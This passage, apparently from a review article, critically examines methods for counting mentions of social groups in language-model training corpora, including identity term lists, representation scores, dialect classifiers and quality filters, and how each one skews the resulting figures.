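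Smith and colleagues designed the list for writing test sentences, which affects how well it works as a search tool. It includes "single", "engaged", "broke", "hot" and "independent". In a test sentence such as "I'm a single grandmother", "single" can only describe a person, but in web text it might describe a hotel room or refer to a pop song.

The grouping of terms can also mislead. The race and ethnicity axis follows the categories of the 2020 US census, so "Middle Eastern" and "Arabic" are grouped with "white" and "European". A researcher who added up the groups as published would count an article about Middle Eastern immigrants as a mention of white people. The list also has very few terms for combined groups. Smith and colleagues write that a more intersectional version would include pairs of descriptors, such as "queer person of color".

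*TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023), from Google Research, presents a much longer list called TIDAL, which has 15,123 terms but covers only three categories. Race, nationality and ethnicity account for 13,762 of the terms, gender and sexuality for 1,046, and religion for 355. Most of the entries are variants, including about 10,000 compounds such as "trans folks", and the paper's counts of distinct main terms range from 1,277 to 1,565. TIDAL has no categories for age or disability, so the shorter HolisticBias is the better choice for finding mentions of older or disabled people.

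Klu and Sethi took their first terms from United Nations population tables, a coding scheme for political events that includes about 650 ethnic groups, a Wikipedia list of words for nationalities, and glossaries from two American LGBTQ+ organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign. Linguists and paid contributors then added plurals, other grammatical forms and common misspellings, and recorded whether each term was insulting and whether it had meanings unrelated to identity. The contributors worked mainly from dictionaries and encyclopedias, whereas Smith and colleagues sought out members of the groups. Klu and Sethi acknowledge that crowd-sourcing alone does not bring in many perspectives, and they recommend giving the groups a larger role in future lists.

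Klu and Sethi also tested TIDAL on online comments that people had already labelled with the groups mentioned, so both false matches and missed mentions could be counted. A search for whole words, including all variants, produced 4,523 false matches for race, nationality and ethnicity and missed only 27 mentions. For religion, it produced 206 false matches and missed 804 mentions. The same list and method therefore overcounted race, nationality and ethnicity by about 4,500 and undercounted religion by about 600. These figures are approximate because they noticed that some of the human labels were wrong.

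### Where the errors come from

Many false matches come from words with more than one meaning, such as "pan", which can be short for "pansexual". Meta removed "black" and "straight" from its table for this reason. Smith and colleagues found indirect evidence of how misleading such words can be. They compared how often each identity term drew a confused reply from a chatbot with how often the term appeared in the chatbot's training data. Common terms rarely drew confused replies, but "pan", "ace" and "poly" were exceptions. In the training data, "pan" probably appeared mostly in recipes and rarely described a person.

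Word lists also miss mentions because vocabulary changes, which Díaz and colleagues warned about. HolisticBias includes "handicapped" because people still use it, but it lacks "Negro" and "colored", which American newspapers printed for much of the twentieth century. In a corpus with many digitised newspapers, it would miss a large number of references to Black people. Lists can also miss new words, as a list of 19,050 terms did with those used on the incel forum.

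Smith and colleagues left out the most offensive slurs because developers can block those with other tools. That makes sense for testing a chatbot, but a corpus count without those words misses some of the most hostile mentions, so a group that attracts a lot of abuse seems rarer than it is, and the remaining text about it seems friendlier. TIDAL includes insulting terms and marks 216 of its entries as pejorative. Names that people use within a group can be just as easy to miss. HolisticBias includes "enby", an informal word for a nonbinary person, but someone outside the community might not think of it. A list of formal names will tend to find news reports about nonbinary people more reliably than conversations between them.

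Adding words to the list helps little for unmarked groups, which writers usually leave unnamed. A low count for straight people is accurate if "true mentions" in the equation means passages that name the group, but if it means passages that describe the group's members, the list catches a tiny fraction of them. Some researchers use first names or pronouns to find passages that don't name the group.

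Spelling differences cause many smaller omissions. HolisticBias has both "nonbinary" and "non-binary", but it has "Muslim" without "Muslims", so a strict search would miss the plural. In Klu and Sethi's test, a search for the main terms alone missed 1,298 mentions of religion, compared with 804 when the search included every variant. Looser matching is not a good solution because it adds false matches, such as "asian" inside "Caucasian". When Klu and Sethi matched strings of letters anywhere in a word, false matches for race, nationality and ethnicity rose from 4,523 to 24,665.

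Both lists are in English. In a multilingual corpus, an English list misses the largest share of mentions for groups that people discuss mainly in other languages. Translating the list may introduce new errors. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* gives the example of "kathoey", an accepted Thai term for trans people, which translation software rendered as an offensive English word. A researcher who translated a whole list automatically could end up searching for insults instead of the groups' ordinary names.

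### Nonbinary pronouns in Wikipedia

Words from other languages can also produce false matches, even in a corpus meant to be entirely in English. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* examined the matches from the count of neopronouns in the English Wikipedia and found that most had nothing to do with gender. "Xe" was usually the name of an organisation, "Ze" was mostly a Polish word, and some of the other matches came from descriptions of syllables.

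A word embedding trained on the same text supported this. The nearest neighbours of "she" included "her" and "woman", while those of "ze" included "gan" and "zo", and those of "xe" included "gtx" and "py". Anyone with a term list could use the same quick check. If the nearest neighbours of an identity term have nothing to do with people, most of its matches are probably false.

The equation shows why false matches distort counts of neopronouns so much. Five thousand of them would add about 0.1% to Wikipedia's 4.8 million uses of "she", too little to notice, but would make up two-thirds of the 7,400 matches for "ze". Wikipedia's higher count for "ze" than "xe" therefore reflects the Polish word "ze" more than references to nonbinary people.

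The researchers also looked at the Non-Binary Wiki, where the pronouns do refer to nonbinary people. Most of its articles are short biographies with little variety in sentence structure, and Western cultures dominate them. It is a useful source of genuine examples, but it cannot show how common the pronouns are elsewhere.

### How results change with the list

The choice of list also affects studies of portrayal. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias, and examined where the lists came from and how much they affected the results. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier research on bias, and only five had lists that the researchers had selected by hand for the purpose. Some lists contained stereotypes. One used "mom" to represent domestic work, and another used "fat" and "wrinkled" to represent ugliness.

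In their main comparison, Antoniak and Mimno took six published lists meant to represent women. They trained one set of word embeddings on Goodreads reviews of romance novels and another on reviews of history and biography. For each list, they averaged the positions of its words and measured how close the average was to a set of unpleasant words, such as "divorce" and "jail". The six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews, but the results varied widely in the history and biography reviews, so the apparent strength of the association between women and unpleasantness depended on which list the researcher used. They found similar variation in an embedding Google had trained on a very large collection of news.

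One of the six lists makes the comparison look somewhat worse than it should. It contains jobs stereotypically associated with women, such as "nanny" and "hairdresser", which we wouldn't expect to behave exactly like "woman" and "girl". But lists of ordinary gendered words also differed in other tests. Antoniak and Mimno calculated a score from 0 to 1 for how clearly an embedding separates a female list from a male one. Family words such as "sister" and "mother", paired with "brother" and "father", scored 0.909. A pair of lists containing "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" and their male equivalents scored only 0.375.

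Antoniak and Mimno published their collection of lists but not their code, so van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the code from the description in the paper, with advice from Antoniak by email. They reproduced most of the results, including the variation between lists for women, but could not match the reported vocabulary sizes. They found about 110,000 different words in the *New York Times* articles, where the original paper gives about 163,000. Antoniak and Mimno had also found that, in Wikipedia articles, a standard measure of bias worked less well when the two lists being compared were similar in meaning. Van der Togt and colleagues extended this test to more corpora and found the same pattern in the news articles, but it was almost absent or slightly reversed in the Goodreads reviews.

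The reproduction used the same lists and corpora, so it is better evidence that the calculations were correct than that the problem is general. Both studies also measured associations rather than frequencies, and counts should be even more sensitive to the list. Leaving "mother" out of a list for women slightly shifts the average position of the list's words, but it removes every occurrence of "mother" from a count.

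### Checking what each word means

One remedy for false matches is word-sense disambiguation, in which a program uses context to decide which meaning of a word is intended. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues built such a system at IBM for pretraining corpora, described in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025). They applied it to sentences from more than 3 million English documents in Common Crawl.

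The system first searches for 97 keywords in 10 classes, such as religion, disability and nationality. Each keyword has a short definition, such as "a person of asian race/ethnicity", and a classifier decides whether the keyword has that meaning in the sentence. Udagawa and colleagues collected 1,000 sentences for each keyword and had a large language model, Mixtral-8x22B, label them. They trained the classifier, a much smaller model, on those labels because running the large model on a whole corpus would be too expensive.

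The published examples are encouraging. The classifier accepts "vegan" in a sentence about someone's wife and rejects it in one about nail colour. It also rejects "poor reviews", "female fireflies" and a photographer whose first name is Christian. A plain keyword search would have counted all of these.

Udagawa and colleagues report accuracy as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The small model and Mixtral had an average kappa of about 0.59. For a few keywords that people also labelled, agreement among the people, and between people and models, ranged from 0.56 to 0.70. Udagawa and colleagues conclude that their models are close to human level, which seems fair, but the people agreed only moderately with each other. Kappa also does not show whether the mistakes are mainly false matches or missed mentions, or whether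 they affect some groups more than others. When Mixtral was unsure, the researchers counted its answer as a no, which probably makes the classifier more likely to miss indirect references.

Klu and Sethi's test of TIDAL separates the two kinds of error. They compared a search for the main terms with the same search limited to matches where the term modified a word for a person.

| Category | False matches without filter | False matches with filter | Missed without filter | Missed with filter |
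|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, nationality and ethnicity | 4,079 | 2,764 | 32 | 586 |
| Religion | 197 | 164 | 1,298 | 1,571 |
| Gender and sexuality | 2,270 | 2,214 | 103 | 240 |

For race, nationality and ethnicity, the filter removed 1,315 false matches and lost 554 genuine ones, which reduced total errors. For religion, it removed 33 false matches and lost 273 genuine ones, which worsened an existing undercount. The filter is cruder than the IBM classifier, which uses the whole sentence, but this result is a good reason to report errors separately for each group.

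Even an accurate classifier produces many false matches when the meaning it is looking for is very rare. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* describes a classifier built on BERT, Google's 2018 model, and trained to tell singular "they" from plural "they". On a set of sentences in which every "they" was plural, it was right 67.7% of the time. If almost all of Wikipedia's 4.9 million uses of "they" are plural, a classifier with that error rate would wrongly label about 1.6 million as singular. A current model would do much better, but an error rate of 1% would still produce about 49,000 false matches, more than ten times the 4,500 matches for "xe".

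Disambiguation also cannot recover mentions that the keyword search never found. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their list has no terms for age and is incomplete in other classes. They used language models to suggest keywords and then edited the list by hand, but its gender and sexuality class has only five: "female", "male", "nonbinary", "queer" and "trans". A document about a lesbian couple that used none of those words would be missed. Even when the list has the right words, people who belong to more than one group are still hard to count, because the classifier judges each keyword separately and does not check whether two of them describe the same person.

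## A score for how evenly groups appear

A developer who has counted mentions of several groups may want one number for how uneven the counts are. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) calculate one in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*. Their pipeline builds a word list for each group, measures how evenly the groups appear, deletes strongly stereotyped sentences and rewrites others to even out the counts. They ran it for gender, age and religion on Small Heap, a collection of 50 million tokens from OpenWebText2, news sites and the English Wikipedia.

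### What the EU AI Act requires

Görge and colleagues built the pipeline because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to find and reduce bias in data, but practical guidance on doing this for text is lacking. Existing fairness toolkits mostly handle structured tables or model outputs.

The legal duty is narrower than their summary suggests. It comes from Article 10 and covers only high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and education. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures against the biases they find. The data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, but the article specifies no metric and does not require equal numbers of mentions.

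The duty also does not apply yet. The EU published amendments to the Act on 24 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The delay gives a European committee time to finish the technical standards. *Data and data governance guideline*, from Spain's AI supervisor AESIA, lists one on managing bias as still under development.

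Companies that train general-purpose models have a lighter duty. According to the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu, their technical documentation must cover "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable". A new provision, Article 4a, lets them process sensitive personal data under strict safeguards to look for bias, but states that it creates no obligation to do so. The Act therefore doesn't require developers of general-purpose language models to calculate a score like this one.

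### Building the word lists

For each group on an axis, the pipeline builds a list in four steps:

1. A language model proposes words. Görge and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for 300 words per group, repeated the request 15 times and merged the answers. Further prompts ask for plurals and for counterparts, such as "groom" for "bride".
2. A program counts how often each word occurs in a reference corpus.
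3. The program deletes words that never occur.
4. The program selects the top candidates, either by frequency or in the order the model produced them, and a person checks each one.

The person applies six criteria to each word. It must be a category label, meaning that people use it to refer to the group or a member of it. It must be linguistically correct, and it must be unambiguous, so that it fits only one group on the axis. It must not depend on an association, as "nurse" does for women. It must be simple, which rules out a label joined to a neutral word, such as "male developer". It must not be a proper name.

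Görge and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 after comparing it with Llama 3.3-70B on an existing list of 171 pairs of gendered words. GPT-4.1 produced about 80% of the female words and 84% of the male ones, while Llama produced just over half of each. For gender, human reviewers checked 324 pairs and kept 142. They rejected "manager" as ambiguous and "manageress" as archaic. For age and religion, sorting by frequency put vague words at the top, such as "community" for Christianity, so the researchers checked the first 100 words GPT-4.1 produced for each group. The table gives the number of words kept and how often they occur in Small Heap. The shares in the last column are calculated from the published counts.

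| Axis | Group | Words on the list | Mentions | Share of the axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | 142 | 592,243 | 71.6% |
| Gender | Female | 142 | 235,461 | 28.4% |
| Age | Young | 83 | 42,281 | 68.9% |
| Age | Old | 81 | 12,101 | 19.7% |
| Age | Middle-aged | 19 | 6,977 | 11.4% |
| Religion | Christianity | 53 | 16,725 | 60.9% |
| Religion | Islam | 75 | 5,416 | 19.7% |
| Religion | Judaism | 38 | 4,227 | 15.4% |
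| Religion | Hinduism | 33 | 724 | 2.6% |
| Religion | Buddhism | 18 | 377 | 1.4% |

The criteria are sensible, but the published lists break several of them, and only one team member did the checking. The list for Judaism includes the surnames "cohen" and "levi". The paper gives "chaturvedi" as an example of a name removed from the Hindu list, but it is still there. The words for old people include "ancient", "sage" and "veteran", and those for middle-aged people include "boomer", although the youngest baby boomers are now over 60. A larger problem is that the religion lists contain "christian", "muslim" and "jew" but not their plurals. Unless the software also matches plurals, the religion counts omit some of the most common words for these groups.

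Görge and colleagues tested whether their word lists were long enough by adding each group's words in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent, and recalculating the score each time. For gender, the score changed by less than 0.00001 per step once the lists reached 30 words. The scores for age and religion also levelled off. The researchers take this as a sign that the score is close to the value a complete vocabulary would give. But a score will nearly always level off when words are added in this order, because each one adds fewer mentions than the last. The test shows that the rare words on the lists have little effect on the score, but it can't show the effect of a common word that is missing from them, such as "Muslims".

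### The Demographic Representation Score

The pipeline summarises the counts for each axis as a Demographic Representation Score, or DR:

DR = ½ Σ |group share − 1/M|

M is the number of groups on the axis, and a group's share is its mentions divided by the mentions of all M groups. The formula adds up the absolute difference between each share and an equal share, 1/M, and halves the total. The result is the fraction of mentions that would have to move from over-represented to under-represented groups to make all shares equal.

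Suppose a corpus mentions five religions in the proportions 70%, 15%, 8%, 5% and 2%. An equal share would be 20%, so the proportions differ from it by 50, 5, 12, 15 and 18 percentage points. These differences add up to 100, and half of that is 50 points, so DR = 0.5. To make the shares equal, half of all mentions would have to move from the largest religion to the other four.

This example is impossible according to the paper, which gives the maximum score for M groups as 1/M, or 0.2 for five groups. The correct maximum is 1 − 1/M. If one group receives every mention, its share is 1 − 1/M above the equal share, and the other groups' shares fall below it by the same total. Both expressions equal 0.5 for two groups, so the error doesn't affect gender. It affects the other axes, where the paper's scores of 0.355 for age and 0.409 for religion exceed its stated limits of 0.333 and 0.2.

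Görge and colleagues rightly advise readers to consider the maximum score when they compare axes. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides the same distance by this maximum, 1 − 1/M, so that every score runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, Small Heap scores 0.43 for gender, 0.53 for age and 0.51 for religion. Age is then slightly more uneven than religion, although its original score is lower.

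The score responds to changes in a corpus. It fell from 0.216 to 0.145 on a version of Small Heap in which other researchers had replaced many gendered words with neutral ones. But it can stay the same when the shares of small groups change. Christianity is the only religion in Small Heap with more than an equal share, so the religion score is Christianity's 60.9% minus the equal share of 20%. If every mention of Buddhism became a mention of Hinduism, the score would not change. Görge and colleagues recommend reading the score alongside the counts, and for small groups the counts are much more informative.

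### Whether to divide by the length of the list

A group with 75 words on its list has more chances to match than a group with 18. One possible correction is to divide each group's count by the length of its list before calculating the shares. Görge and colleagues decided against this, although they took the score from HELM, a benchmark for language models that does make the correction. They write that HELM does so to compare lists of different sizes fairly.

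Like the pipeline, the formula published in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced HELM, adds up the raw counts and converts them to shares without dividing by list length. HELM's software may work differently, but dividing would have changed little in HELM because its lists are almost the same length. The lists for women, men, Asian surnames and white surnames have 20 words each, and the one for Hispanic surnames has 16.

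Dividing Small Heap's published counts by list length reduces the score for age from 0.355 to 0.19 and moves middle-aged people from last place to second, ahead of old people. For religion, the correction reduces the score only from 0.41 to 0.39, but it moves Judaism ahead of Islam.

Dividing by the number of words on a list penalises thorough lists, because a few words usually account for most of the mentions. If a researcher added 53 very rare denominations to the Christian list, the number of mentions would hardly change, yet the corrected count would halve. Dividing would be reasonable if every word on a list were about equally common.

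Görge and colleagues give a different reason for using raw counts. They argue that English has more words for Christians than for Buddhists, so correcting for list length would remove a feature of the language and hide the true distribution. This is only partly convincing, because the length of their lists also depends on what GPT-4.1 suggested and what one person accepted. Their longest religion list is for Islam, with 22 more words than the list for Christianity. Raw counts are still the better choice, but they measure the true distribution only if the lists catch a similar share of each group's mentions.

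Counting with word lists of equal length is a more useful check. Görge and colleagues did this for age, using the 19 most frequent words for each age group. The order of the groups stayed the same, and the score changed by only 0.0083.

### Equal shares as a target

The score treats any departure from equal shares as bias. Equal shares are close to the actual population split for gender, but not for religion. The world has roughly 2.3 billion Christians, 2 billion Muslims, 1.2 billion Hindus, 300 million Buddhists and 15 million Jews. A corpus that mentioned the five religions in these proportions would score about 0.35, not far below Small Heap's 0.41. A score of 0 would require as many mentions of Jews as of Muslims. The choice of groups is also debatable. Görge and colleagues describe the five as the most widespread religions by membership, but Sikhism has more followers than Judaism.

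*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) prefers equal shares to population shares because equal shares give under-represented groups more visibility and avoid repeating historical bias. That argument is stronger for stories a model invents, where any character could belong to any group, than for a corpus of news about real people. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* instead assesses the HolisticBias list against population figures, and uses equal shares only for axes where it considers those figures unreliable.

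Görge and colleagues acknowledge that some imbalance may be acceptable or even necessary, and note that a user can replace 1/M with each group's share of the population. The user still has to justify the target. The wording of Article 10 suggests basing it on the people a system will serve. For a tool that screens job applicants in Poland, neither equal shares for five religions nor their shares of the world population would be an obvious choice.

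### Empty intersections

The pipeline analyses one axis at a time, which Görge and colleagues list as a limitation. A corpus can therefore score perfectly on every axis and still leave out whole groups. Suppose a corpus mentions only Muslim men and Christian women, in equal numbers:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Christian | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

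Half of the mentions are of men and half are of women, so DR for gender is 0. DR for religion is also 0, because half of the mentions are of Muslims and half are of Christians. If we treat each of the four combinations of gender and religion as a group, an equal share is 25%. Every group is 25 points away from that share, so DR = ½ × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, out of a maximum of 0.75 for four groups. The separate scores for gender and religion don't show that Muslim women and Christian men are never mentioned.

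The formula works for combined groups, as this example shows, but the pipeline has no way to count them. Its rule against compound terms prevents double counting, because a list with both "male" and "male developer" would match the same words twice. The rule mentions only a label joined to a neutral word, so it does not clearly exclude "Black women", which joins two labels. However, the software still cannot count "Black women" as a combined group, because it looks for single words. If someone added an axis for race, the software would count "Black women" once on each axis and lose the combination, as Yoder and colleagues did with "white women". A program could avoid double counting without this loss by searching for the longest phrases first and skipping any words it had already matched.

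One-word names for combined groups appear on the lists, but the pipeline counts them on only one axis. "Muslimah", meaning a Muslim woman, is on the list for Islam but not the list for women. "Schoolgirl" is on the list for women but not the list for young people, even though that list includes "schoolchild".

The stereotype filter comes closer to recognising combined groups. It uses a language model to write out the full label for the people in a sentence, which Görge and colleagues explain preserves the difference between "young woman" and "woman". A researcher could use the pipeline's records to count combined groups, at least in the sentences that its word lists find. The filter can also remove sentences about such groups by mistake. In one of the paper's false alarms, "he's a muslim somali immigrant" scored above the threshold for deletion although it contains no stereotype.

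### Rewriting sentences to balance the counts

The pipeline evens out the counts with counterfactual data augmentation, which replaces a word for one group with a word for another. For example, "He is a software developer" becomes "She is a software developer". The new sentence replaces the old one, so the corpus does not grow.

Görge and colleagues compared a basic version with a more careful one. The basic version changes each eligible sentence with 50% probability and picks the new word largely at random. The careful version skips any sentence that contains a year or one of a set of political and historical words, because changing a real president's gender, for example, would make the sentence false. It uses a language model to choose most of the replacements and another check to reject ungrammatical or untrue results. One person then judged 100 sentences per method and axis, counting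 an unchanged sentence as correct if leaving it alone was justified.

| Axis | Original DR | DR after basic version | Correct decisions, basic | DR after careful version | Correct decisions, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% | 0.378 | 46% |

The careful version worked well for gender. For age and religion, the basic version greatly improved the score but made most of its decisions wrongly, while the careful version barely changed the score. Görge and colleagues explain that gendered words are often incidental, so "she" can become "he" in a sentence about an engineer without affecting anything else. Writers seldom mention age or religion unless it is relevant, and changing the religion then makes the sentence false or absurd. Even the instructions for the careful version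 include a dubious example, which rewrites a sentence about a Buddhist as "The Jewish monk meditated daily". A developer who judged a corpus by its DR alone would choose the basic version for age and religion and damage the text.

### Effects on models

Görge and colleagues then tested whether balanced text makes a model less biased, looking only at gender. They took three models, with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and fine-tuned each one, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text. Many earlier studies compared a model fine-tuned on balanced text with the original model, so they could not separate the effect of balancing from that of extra training. Görge and colleagues added a version fine-tuned on a similar amount of unaltered text from Small Heap.

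The table shows some of the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. RedditBias and BBQ measure different kinds of bias, and each has an ideal score of 0. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative, with an ideal of 0.5. The last two columns give the DR of the model's completions and the gender that appears most often in them, from a test by Görge and colleagues in which the model completes sentences such as "The nurse is a".

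| Training | RedditBias | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ | Stereotypically female jobs | Stereotypically male jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −4.75 | 0.641 | 0.112 | 0.211 (female) | 0.290 (male) |
| Unaltered text | −1.16 | 0.603 | 0.016 | 0.100 (female) | 0.304 (male) |
| Basic version | −1.41 | 0.631 | 0.056 | 0.349 (female) | 0.138 (female) |
| Careful version | −1.55 | 0.625 | 0.077 | 0.245 (female) | 0.026 (male) |

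On all three standard tests, the model showed less bias after extra training on either balanced or unaltered text. Unaltered text reduced bias more, so the improvement probably came from the extra training. On HONEST, a test of hurtful completions, balanced text had a very small advantage for this model. Results for the two smaller models were also mixed.

The job test shows a clearer effect. Unaltered text did not reduce the preference for men in stereotypically male jobs, while the careful version almost eliminated it. However, both balanced versions made the model associate stereotypically female jobs with women more strongly than unaltered text did. This is probably because the pipeline only changed male words to female ones, so women appeared more often in every kind of job, including nursing. In the smallest model, though, the careful version turned a male preference of 0.143 in stereotypically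 male jobs into a female preference of 0.146, which is no closer to balance.

*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), which turns the AI Act's principles into tests for language models, warns that examining data in isolation often fails to reveal unfair effects, and these results fit that warning. They are weaker evidence about pretraining, because Görge and colleagues fine-tuned on about 19 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what the models had already learned from. They suggest that so little text may be unable to undo earlier bias. A model trained on balanced text from the start might behave differently, but they did not train one because of the cost.

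## Text by a group, text about it, and what filters remove

The counts described so far, from Meta's table of descriptors to the Demographic Representation Score, all measure text about a group rather than text by its members. Researchers can study who wrote books by looking up the authors. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) describes a collection of books sorted by decade. Its overlap with Books3, a set of about 200,000 books used to train language models, rises from 59% for the 1950s to 92% for the 2000s. Male authors outnumber female authors, though by less in recent decades, and white, heterosexual and Christian authors are the largest groups by race, sexual orientation and religion. The result for sexual orientation is probably the least reliable, since it depends on what authors made public.

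Web pages seldom include information about the writer's social group, so researchers have tried to infer it from the dialect of the text or from what website owners write about themselves.

### Searching for African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. Many but not all Black Americans use it, as do some other people. Its features include "be" for habitual actions, as in "he be driving", and sentences without "is", as in "he at home". *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much African American Language appears in 12 open, mainly English corpora.

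Deas and colleagues used a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and US census figures on race and ethnicity, so it had learned which words are more common where more Black people live. It gives each text four probabilities, for African American, Hispanic-aligned, white-aligned and other English. They counted a document as African American Language if that was the most probable of the four. They sampled the four largest corpora and searched the others in full.

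| Corpus | Share of documents classified as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Deas and colleagues treat FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because it keeps only educational pages, and they report a range of 0.007% to 0.18% for the other datasets. The 0.18% figure is uncertain. It has a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, and dividing the published number of matches by the published sample size gives 0.39%, which is still less than one document in 200.

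### What native speakers made of the matches

Three annotators then read 1,054 of the matching texts from C4, including some that C4's developers had filtered out. All three described themselves as native speakers of African American Language and had a background in linguistics or computational linguistics. They first judged whether a person had written each text and whether it contained any features of the dialect.

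| Probability given by the classifier | Documents in C4 | Share in which annotators found the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The annotators rejected more than half of the matches in every confidence band, and the most in the highest band. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and names of performers such as Lil Wayne. A page of rappers' names probably scores higher than a real conversation because it contains hardly any neutral words.

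The annotators' judgements, weighted by the size of each band, imply that about 42% of these documents contain the dialect. If that held for all 280,604 matches in C4, the true share would be about 0.03% instead of 0.07%. But the bands cover only about 60,000 documents, and the annotators read none of the remaining matches, which presumably scored below 0.5. Deas and colleagues also did not estimate how much the classifier misses. A long article in mainstream English that quotes a few lines of African American Language would probably count as white-aligned.

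When a text contained the dialect, the annotators judged whether a native speaker had written it. They thought this unlikely for 51% of such texts in C4. About 70% of the doubtful texts did not seem to be written by a person, and the others included social media posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell things. Annotators can be wrong about this. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, annotators judged 21% of human-written texts to be unnatural or probably not human, though that rate is far below 51%.

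Song lyrics are another source. Nearly 12% of the matching documents in C4 share a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider this a lower bound because no collection of lyrics is complete, although some eight-token runs are everyday phrases, which could inflate the figure. The lyrics may be authentic, but people rarely use that kind of language with a doctor or a chatbot.

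The results on stereotypes are much weaker. The annotators' ratings imply that 24.5% of the dialect texts in C4 reinforce stereotypes of the dialect or its speakers, and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a model to generate. The annotators agreed fairly well on the question about native speakers (Cohen's kappa of 0.62), but their agreement on stereotypes was no better than chance (−0.02), and that calculation used only about 14 texts. Deas and colleagues deliberately left "stereotype" loosely defined to get personal views, and they expected disagreement. That choice is reasonable, but it makes 24.5% an average of three people's opinions, and three other native speakers might have produced a very different figure.

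### Why the population is a poor baseline for a dialect

Deas and colleagues conclude that all the corpora under-represent African American Language compared with US demographics. Roughly 13% of Americans are Black, so C4's representation ratio would be about 0.07 / 13, or 0.005.

This ratio compares a share of documents in a dialect with a share of people, many of whom don't speak the dialect or don't use it when they write for strangers. A woman who speaks African American Language at home may write her clinic's web page in mainstream English. The right baseline would be African American Language's share of all public English writing, from any country, which Deas and colleagues do not estimate. Their comparisons between corpora are more useful because they applied the same classifier to each one. Dolma's share is about 17 times RedPajama's, a difference that is hard to explain by false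 matches alone.

A dialect count is also an imperfect measure of authorship. It misses text that group members write in standard English, such as a physics textbook by a Black author, and includes text by others who imitate the dialect, such as a bank.

How developers should respond to the shortage is unclear. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, tested versions of Gemini and GPT on transcripts of real conversations and found that models that recognise the dialect do not reliably use it. They want training data to represent dialects differently. However, Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, so improving how well models understand the dialect may matter more than getting them to imitate it.

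### Website owners who describe themselves

For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected information about authors from the pages where they introduce themselves. They searched Common Crawl for websites with an "about" page, found 10.3 million, and paired each "about" page with a random page from the same site. Organisations ran about three-quarters of the sites. For sites run by individuals, a language model extracted the roles they claimed, such as "designer" or "mother". Another program used place names to assign a country to 63% of all the sites, with about 91% accuracy.

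Lucy and colleagues then ran the random pages through ten filters that developers had used to select English or "high-quality" text. In one test they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, so a filter that treated all groups alike would remove about 10% of each group's pages. A classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia removed 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "momma" and 21% of those by wedding planners. Another, trained to prefer Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. When they kept only the highest-scoring 10%, this second classifier kept 38% of the pages by news correspondents.

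The quality classifiers responded more strongly to topic than to the author's region, so a group can lose text because of what its members write about. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because pages from Asia more often mix English with another language. A count of identity terms would miss most of these losses, because members of a group can write about topics such as wedding seating plans without naming any social group.

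Self-description works best for jobs and places. It gives good evidence about authors who are home inspectors, for example, but almost none about authors who are Black women, because people seldom state their race or gender on these pages. Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender for that reason, and because guessing would risk mislabelling people. They found only about 21 websites whose "about" page used neopronouns more than any other pronouns.

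### The C4 blocklist

Counts by author and by mention usually describe a corpus that its developers have already filtered. The developers of C4, the best-known example, discarded every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

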